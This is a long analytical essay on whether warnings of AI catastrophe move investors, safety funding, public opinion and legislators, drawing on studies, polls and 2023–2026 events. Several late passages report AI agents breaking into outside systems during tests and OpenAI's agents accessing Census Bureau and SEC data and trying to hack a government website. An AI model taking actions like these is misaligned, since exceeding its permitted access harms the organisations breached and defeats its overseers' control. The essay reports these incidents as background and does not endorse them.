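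Four kinds of risk had a match: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. For each, Shen calculated the daily amount of news and how much of it was unexpected, given the day before. Shen then estimated a beta for every American share, much as in an event study but with unexpected news instead of the market's return. Finally, Shen compared the fifth of companies whose shares rose most on such news with the fifth whose shares rose least.

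Of the four kinds of news, only news about misinformation showed a reliable effect. Shares in companies with a high beta for that news returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares in those with a low beta, or roughly 6% a year, after adjusting for known patterns such as the tendency of stocks that have risen recently to keep rising. Without that adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month and could easily have been chance.

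With four tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will be significant by luck is about 19% if the tests are independent. Shen's evidence is somewhat stronger than that, because a joint test of all four was also significant and the misinformation result held up under many changes of method. But the "misinformation" label is misleading, because the measure comes from a single topic dominated by elections, government policy and AI regulation, and its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen concludes that investors were probably responding to how clear AI policy was. That is closer to Kedrosky's remark about the White House than to a fear of false news.

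Shen could not test the risk of extinction. It fits most naturally under the failure of AI systems themselves, one of MIT's seven categories, but none of the topics matched that category closely enough. Some of the articles were about extinction, including an interview with a "godfather" of AI who was still worried about it, but the sorting program never put them in a topic of their own. So the study gives no reason to think that investors ignore extinction or that they pay extra for it.

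### Did the warnings cause the boom?

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the bigger claim that talk of catastrophe helped to create the boom in AI investment. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a single year to $25.2 billion in 2023, and talk of extinction grew over the same period. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 can explain both, because investors saw that the technology would sell and everyone else saw that it was advancing faster than they had thought.

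The dates support Swoboda and colleagues. Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the letter asking for a pause and four months before the statement on extinction. They also point out that many warnings don't describe an all-powerful machine. A warning that terrorists could use existing models to help make a biological weapon gives investors little reason to buy shares.

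ChatGPT explains why money poured into the industry, but not how that money was divided among companies. Anthropic's early history suggests that warnings made it look more serious or more responsible than its rivals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on existential risk, led its first investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud and whose charitable fund also paid for such research, led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. Both rounds came before ChatGPT, and the founders' fears very likely played some part in them.

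Those two rounds came to $704 million, about half a percent of the $133 billion that Anthropic had raised by May 2026. By then its investors included some of the world's largest funds and technology companies, which could base their decisions on its revenue. But the early money mattered more than its size suggests, because without it the company might not have survived long enough to attract the rest. It seems that concern about the danger helped start Anthropic, and that there is no good evidence it brought in the later money.

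People who dismiss the dangers of AI don't struggle to raise money, which is evidence that danger is not what investors want. Mistral, a French company whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has compared talk of human-level AI to an attempt to create God, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Yann LeCun, who considers fears of extinction preposterous, raised about $1 billion for a new company in March 2026, before it had anything to sell. Marc Andreessen's firm raised more than $15 billion for its funds in January 2026, although not all of that is for AI. Meta, where LeCun was still chief AI scientist, borrowed $30 billion in October 2025 while spending heavily on data centres.

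These sums are mostly smaller than Anthropic's, but the comparison isn't a fair test of whether warnings bring in money. Anthropic had better models and far more revenue than Mistral, and lenders trusted Meta because of its advertising business. A fair test would compare two laboratories with equally good models, one led by someone who warns about AI risk and one by someone who reassures people about it. Hardly any such pairs exist, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all signed public warnings at some time.

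Companies that warn about AI could be richer on average even if no investor had ever listened to a warning. People who thought early on that AI would become extremely powerful had a reason to fear it and a reason to start a company, so the same belief could have produced both the warnings and the lead. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggests that Anthropic has a more direct way to impress investors. According to DMNews, he accuses the company of boasting to them in private that self-improving AI is its "competitive advantage", which it could do without frightening the public.

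### Money for safety work

Warnings could also bring in money for people who study the danger or campaign against it. The amounts are much smaller, so a single warning or donor could make a visible difference.

| Date | Warning or other event | Money for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on making AI safe and beneficial | Elon Musk gives the Future of Life Institute $10 million |
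| March 2017 | | Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gives OpenAI $30 million |
| May 2021 | | Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder, gives the Future of Life Institute tokens it later valued at about $665 million |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Bankman-Fried's fund collapses; Open Philanthropy gives the Center for AI Safety about $5 million |
| March to May 2023 | Pause letter; statement on extinction | Britain announces £100 million for an AI taskforce (April) |
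| March 2024 | | The US Congress provides $10 million for an AI safety institute |
| February 2025 | | Open Philanthropy offers $40 million for technical safety research |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares after warning of existential risk | Its founders plan to give away shares worth $112 billion |

The largest gift to a campaign group, Buterin's to the Future of Life Institute, came almost two years before the pause letter and may have helped the institute to organise it. The Center for AI Safety received its grant six months before it organised the statement on extinction. The well-known warnings of 2023 therefore can't have persuaded these donors to give, though earlier ones may have, since books about the danger had been in print for years.

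Musk's gift looks like a better example of a warning that brought in money, because he announced it within days of the open letter, but the letter may not have prompted it. Both the letter and the research programme he funded came out of a private conference that the institute had held in Puerto Rico earlier that month. Musk had also been calling AI a threat for months, and a donor who already believes the warning may wait for a good moment to announce a gift.

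The British government announced the £100 million a month after the pause letter and a month before the statement on extinction. At first it described the taskforce largely as a way for Britain to build and use its own AI models safely. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to discuss the risks, and over the summer the taskforce became a team that tested other developers' models for danger. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which has put its funding at £66 million a year. The warnings of that spring probably did more to change what the money was for than to increase it. Although the American government received the same warnings, its institute got less than a tenth as much.

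Funding also depends on donors' fortunes, regardless of what anyone says about AI. When Bankman-Fried's business failed in November 2022, researchers lost grants that his fund had promised them, in the same month that ChatGPT made their subject famous. Someone who looked only at funding might have wrongly concluded that interest in AI safety had collapsed.

Anthropic's share sale could lead to donations far larger than these earlier sums. Its seven co-founders say they plan to donate 80% of their shares, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. With other staff's pledges and the company's contributions, the total could reach $156 billion, Inquisitr reported. The donors haven't promised all of it to AI safety, and its value changes with the share price. The rise on 30 November alone added about $20 billion to the value of the founders' pledges.

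If even a small part of this goes to safety research, many of the people who check Anthropic's claims may come to depend on its shares. They would then have a reason to avoid hurting the company. A researcher might keep quiet about a flaw in its models, or exaggerate a danger that made them sound powerful. Much safety work already depends on AI companies, since they employ the researchers. Anthropic is moving 100 or more people into such work. If each costs it $1 million a year, a plausible figure for senior staff, it will spend more on them than Britain spends on its whole institute.

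Campaigners can gain from alarm too. A group that raises money by warning of extinction would lose donors if it announced that the danger was small, and its staff would lose their jobs. This gives it a motive to interpret the evidence pessimistically, just as an AI company has a motive to judge its own safeguards favourably. The motive doesn't show that the group is wrong, and most people who work for such groups could earn far more at the companies they criticise.

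People who play down the danger can raise money too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, collected $125 million in 2025 from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. At least for political campaigns, reassurance brought in more money than warnings in that period, although the donors to Leading the Future may have cared more about their investments than about reassuring the public.

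Weekly donation records would be the best evidence on campaigners. If a post such as Coxon's brings in money, gifts to groups like Stop AI should have jumped in the second week of September 2026. American charities report their income only once a year, often many months late, so outsiders probably won't see 2026 totals until well into 2027.

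## How do frightening messages change public opinion?

There is little evidence that warnings of catastrophe influence investors, but the general public may respond differently. Psychologists have spent about seventy years testing fear appeals, messages that try to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat.

### How fear appeals work

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed the extended parallel process model, one of the main theories of how people respond to frightening messages. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) describes two judgments people make when they hear a warning. First they judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they judge what Witte calls efficacy, meaning whether the recommended remedy works and whether they could carry it out.

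Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use sunscreen. Someone who thinks it is already too late will try to manage the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the danger or resenting the person who brought it up. Witte calls the first response danger control and the second fear control. People switch from danger control to fear control when the threat starts to seem too big for the remedy. If Witte is right, a campaigner who makes a danger sound worse without offering a better remedy can lose people who were already persuaded.

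Witte's examples show how a warning can fail at either step. In 1988 American officials urged some 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded, because people didn't feel threatened. With nuclear accidents, by contrast, people feel dread but also feel powerless. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened. Human extinction from AI resembles a nuclear accident in that it would be terrible and individuals have no obvious way to prevent it.

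The experiments support part of this theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. People who received the more frightening message ended up closer to what it recommended, by 0.29 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.35). This modest effect puts the average person in that group above about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if there were no effect.

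As Witte would expect, messages that assured people they could do something about the threat had about twice the effect of messages that didn't (0.43 compared with 0.21). Messages without that assurance still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison. Saying that AI will kill everyone may therefore be no more persuasive than saying that it is dangerous.

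### Why extinction may be different

Most of the experiments were about health topics such as smoking, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases. Messages on other subjects worked about as well (0.31, against 0.28 for health), so the subject may not matter much in itself.

The kind of action a message recommends probably matters more. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising. No single action protects a person from a runaway AI the way a vaccine protects against a disease. A frightened citizen can vote, join a protest or write to a representative, but one letter will almost certainly not change the outcome.

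Witte's model also needs some adjustment for risks that only companies and governments can reduce. She counts angry protests by people who live next to a reactor as fear control, a way of coping with fear that leaves the danger unchanged. But protest may be one of the few useful things an ordinary person can do about such risks.

A change of opinion may not last or lead to action. In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the result on the same day as the message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured what people did, and it found that adding fear made no difference to how many got a tetanus vaccine.

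### Jobs, children and extinction

Some people who worry about extinction now think campaigners should talk to the public about something else. This is a question of framing, or which side of an issue a message puts first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

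There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This forces people to choose, whereas someone who rates messages one at a time can call all of them compelling.

Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was also last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about concrete harms close to people's lives.

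The results rank the messages but don't show that any of them changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't measure opinions before and after. They also didn't count how many people went on to act. A message that ranked low could still persuade people. With only three messages on each theme, the wording could also matter a great deal. One message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about jobs may therefore get attention without leading many people to contact a politician.

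Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death. The older experiments give the theory little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions about fear appeals, using 89 samples in which the message contained the word "death", and confirmed none of them. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely.

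A long argument may persuade people more than a single sentence does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

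Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 (61%) didn't change it. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but it can jump 20 points when only a few people near the middle change their answers. This is because people chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%".

Newcomers changed their minds most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if the arguments mostly affected people who hadn't heard them before.

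The study had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same question twice, or from knowing which answer the speaker preferred. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was 50% before the talk, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the study overstates the increase. Soares also helped write the study of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge several of these problems.

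### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If talk of extinction distracts people from present risks, reading about it should make them less concerned about discrimination, false news and lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York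 Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The participants then rated existential and present harms. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

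| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harm, rather than distracting them from it.

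The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051). It didn't appear again in the third, larger experiment. That experiment had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one of each kind, so it wasn't an exact repeat. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few misleading results are likely.

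People thought AI was more likely to cause present harm than existential harm, regardless of what they had read. This may also be why extinction did so badly in the Seismic test.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make individual readers care less about present harm. They don't show what years of such warnings would do, because participants read five headlines once. Participants could also rate both extinction and discrimination as very worrying, but the two issues could still compete for front-page space in newspapers and for time in parliament.

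The critics' best reply is therefore that the distraction affects newsrooms and lawmakers rather than readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and says the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

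There is little evidence on whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. Existential risk was prominent in 2023, when officials discussed it in the White House and 10 Downing Street. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarming coverage of AI often used existential themes. But none of this shows that present harms got less attention as a result. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could also distract people by talking only about future systems and playing down current harms, but they found strong concern about immediate harms in companies' recent statements.

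Internet search data give another hint. Trippenbach and colleagues report that few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. After more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction, journalists still covered a present harm and the public responded to it.

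Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who once argued that warnings about future AI risks distract from present harms, has since said he was wrong. He doesn't think the argument holds for policy either, because campaigners on present and future harms have often benefited from each other's work. A proper test of his view would count the articles, hearings and bills about present harms before and after a major warning. Researchers have run experiments on legislators, who may not react as ordinary readers do.

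### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that a warning from a respected public institution would work better than one from a company with something to gain. They couldn't test this because most of the studies included too little information about the source of the message. The few that varied the source's credibility mostly support their suspicion. In Fukada's 1975 experiment, a more credible source raised the effect from −0.19 to 0.58 when the message offered no remedy and from 0.31 to 0.89 when it did. A small study by de Hoog and colleagues found a slightly larger effect for the less credible source.

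No published experiment seems to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about AI when it comes from a company rather than an independent scientist. This is a serious gap because much of the dispute is about companies that warn about their own products.

The nearest evidence is American survey data in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). People who trust companies to develop AI safely are less likely to support regulation, while people who trust the government to regulate AI are more likely to support it. These are correlations, but they suggest that a company's warning could either increase support for regulation by frightening people or reduce it by making the company look responsible. Gary Marcus suspected the companies of aiming for something like the second effect when he said they were trying to calm the public.

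The second effect may be hard to achieve. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. Someone who distrusts a company might dismiss its warning as marketing, or take it more seriously because the company is admitting something bad about its own product.

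### What polls show

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The year's warnings may not explain this result, because 63% had already said AI was advancing too quickly in February, before Anthropic withheld Mythos and Coxon resigned (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In early May the figure was 71% (YouGov, 2026).

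These polls used different methods, so small differences between them mean little. In Pew's poll, for example, 16% said they weren't sure. Without those people, the February figure would be 75%, higher than September's. The polls show no clear sign that opinion on this question moved during the months when the warnings were loudest, perhaps because most people already agreed.

Other questions do show growing concern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that more Americans than before thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, even though more of them were using it. Seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

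Electricity bills are another reason for hostility to AI, one that doesn't depend on warnings about extinction. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, compared with 21% who said job losses. Support for a new data centre nearby fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly bill.

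The effect of warnings is hard to separate from these other causes. Some of the fear about jobs may itself come from warnings, because AI executives have predicted large job losses. Better AI models give experts more reason to warn and everyone else more reason to worry, so warnings and concern could rise together even if nobody listened to the experts. Companies may also warn more because the public is already worried. Daily polls asking the same question throughout September could have shown any jump in concern after Coxon's post, but polls taken months apart by different organisations can't.

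The September poll does fit the experiments in one respect. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. With shares that large, most adults must have wanted both.

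## Do warnings win lawmakers' attention?

Lawmakers have to notice the public's concern about AI before they can act on it. Researchers measure a legislature's attention by counting hearings, mentions in speeches and posts, and bills introduced. Action means laws passed, money spent and rules enforced, and it is usually much less common than attention.

Counts of bills and hearings can both mislead. A member of Congress can introduce a bill without expecting a vote on it, and a hearing about AI may have nothing to do with its dangers. At a series of hearings in the first week of December 2026, members of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia about Nvidia chips that may have reached China (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). An executive order may also change little. One that President Trump signed in September mainly told federal agencies to call AI "Super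 Intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

### Emails to state legislators

The strongest evidence on attention comes from an experiment that the political scientists Schiff and Schiff ran with an AI think tank in late 2021, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. Each of these three types came in two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics.

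*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China. The other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

To measure engagement, Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher for stories and 28% higher for expert information. These increases are relative, so if a hypothetical 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories and expert information work equally well. Ethics and competition also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

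None of the emails warned of a catastrophe, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fear. Some raised alarming subjects, such as a wrongful arrest or losing a race with China, but Schiff and Schiff didn't compare alarming messages with reassuring ones. Plain information did about as well as a dramatic story, which suggests that campaigners can get a legislator's attention without one. The sender was a think tank with nothing to sell, and in 2021 most legislators had heard little about AI. By 2026 they had heard a great deal, so an alarming email may have had much less effect.

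Clicks are also weak evidence of how legislators will vote. Legislators were more likely to respond in states that had not yet passed any AI law. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, and those resources may affect whether they act as well. Chinnu Paranandi, whose research on state AI laws is featured in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, finds that institutional capacity and party alignments shape where consumer protection policies appear.

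Researchers could test the effect of fear directly by repeating the experiment with different emails. Some offices would get a warning about extinction, some a warning about fraud and some good news about AI. The researchers could then track which legislators sponsored bills and how they voted, as well as what they clicked on.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can show whether officials' opinions changed during a period of prominent warnings, but not why. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

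| Local officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 would be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 would be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points, much more than chance would normally produce between two samples of this size. The gap between the parties also fell from 32 points to 16.

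Altman testified to the Senate, and he and Amodei signed the statement on extinction, while the second survey was under way. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several image generators had also come out since the first survey, and Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other influences. The dates on the questionnaires might help separate these influences. If officials who answered in the first days of June were clearly more worried than those who answered in late May, the extinction statement of 30 May would be a plausible reason, because ChatGPT had already been available for six months by then.

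The officials' specific worries don't seem to echo that statement. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%). More than half (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The letter asking for a pause followed on 22 March, Altman testified in the Senate on 16 May, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May. On 7 June the British government announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order with new standards for AI safety and security.

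The British summit is the event most likely to have resulted from the warnings. ChatGPT's success explains why a government would want a summit on AI, but such a summit could have been about growth or jobs instead. Rishi Sunak chose the dangers of frontier models as the subject two weeks after meeting Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Minutes of that meeting and earlier drafts of the summit plan would show whether he had already decided on it. In any case, the summit mostly gave the dangers attention, since the declaration that the attending governments signed did not bind them to do anything.

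ChatGPT explains the number of bills better than the warnings do. According to figures collected by Hatz and colleagues, AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State bills rose more than fivefold, from about 35 to 191. If the warnings had been the main cause, we might expect the larger increase in Congress, where Altman testified. The comparison is rough because the states started from so few bills. But most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so many of their bills probably came before the pause letter.

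Only 14 of those 191 state bills, about 7%, became law that year, and Congress passed no broad AI law. Many of the new state laws dealt with specific uses, such as policing, the profiling of consumers and deepfakes in political advertisements. A legislator could have become interested in any of these after briefly using ChatGPT or an image generator, without hearing any warning about extinction.

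To help establish who influences whom, researchers classify what the public and policymakers say about AI by theme, then test whether the public's messages predict policymakers' later ones better than policymakers' own earlier messages do. When they applied this method to federal policymakers, public attention to AI tended to come first. On the ethics of AI, though, the public led only when it was talking about the economy. If warnings reach lawmakers through the public, a warning about jobs may therefore be more likely to reach them than one about extinction. But the public could also come first because it responds faster to the same news, so the order doesn't prove influence.

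No analysis of hearings or parliamentary debates seems to have separated warnings of catastrophe from other talk about AI. Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan sorted national AI policy into themes such as innovation and security, which shows what concerned policymakers but not what caused their concern.

### September to December 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation on Tuesday 8 September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. A Reuters report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), described a broader reaction than earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff had drawn, including from lawmakers who rarely say much about AI.

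| Date in 2026 | Warning or other possible cause | Political response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | | Members of both parties propose the FRONTIER Act |
| Summer | AI agents break into outside systems during tests | House committees approve AI bills |
| 8–11 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger agrees with him | Dozens of members of Congress call for action |
| Mid-September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down | Trump calls the danger a hoax; senators press for votes |
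| 29 September | | Companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 4 October | | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for a global framework within a year | |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay in training | |
| Early December | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose advances against encryption | Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI; the task force sets a deadline for outside audits |

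Lawmakers responded quickly in September, and several named Coxon or his warning, so he almost certainly got their attention. But Amodei had been saying similar things for years, as Axios' *The AI twilight zone* points out, without causing anything like this response. Something other than its content must have made Coxon's warning more effective.

Another possible cause is the series of security incidents that summer. According to Axios, Washington was already nervous after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Even campaigners for regulation did not point to the warnings alone. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter in which a coalition demanded binding rules from Senate leaders, citing both "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. The incidents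 may also have made the warnings more persuasive, because a prediction that AI will escape control sounds more plausible just after AI agents have broken into servers.

Another possible explanation is the election, then eight weeks away. Senator Bernie Sanders later said that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Candidates who had heard complaints about data centres and jobs all summer had good reason to speak up about AI, and Coxon gave them an occasion to do so.

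Some of the work attributed to Coxon had begun before he spoke. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited his post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. This seems to be the bill that Ted Cruz said he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The FRONTIER Act was also proposed before the September warnings, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

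Other lawmakers used the moment to promote ideas they already had. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. He argued that advocates keep their proposals ready and wait for an event that makes others willing to listen. If he is right, a warning can improve a bill's chances even when it didn't influence the bill's contents.

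Researchers could separate these causes with better data. Posts on X are time-stamped, so researchers could count hourly posts about AI by members of Congress and compare the increase after Coxon's resignation with the increase after each security incident. They could also record which event each post mentions. To separate the effect of warnings from that of new capabilities, they would need examples of model releases without warnings and of warnings made when no new model was in the news.

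The FRONTIER Act allows another comparison because it has versions from before and after the warnings. The July bill would have set uniform national standards to prevent rules from varying by state. Hashim and colleagues report that by December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised it to leave stronger state laws in place. But Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner in July, was no longer formally a sponsor, so the change may have more to do with who wrote the new version than with anything Coxon said.

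### Little action from Congress

All this attention produced few votes. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy, Sanders and Josh Hawley each had a bill, and Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

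Coxon's warning of extinction, the most widely read so far, spread when the House had only four working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson used some of that time for a bill on data centres' electricity costs, and the House passed it on 16 September, in the week after the warning. The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need.

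The senior Democrat on one House committee was also unmoved, telling Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about the subject. That support was therefore closer to a sign of inattention than of attention.

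The White House did more than Congress, although it denied that there was a problem. Its industry accord of 29 September was voluntary, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December, the group had told frontier model developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

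That deadline, if it is enforced, is closer to action than anything Congress had done by then. The warnings may have contributed, but the government had also experienced the danger directly. In September it became known that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Those incidents would have given the administration reason to want audits even if it distrusted every AI executive.

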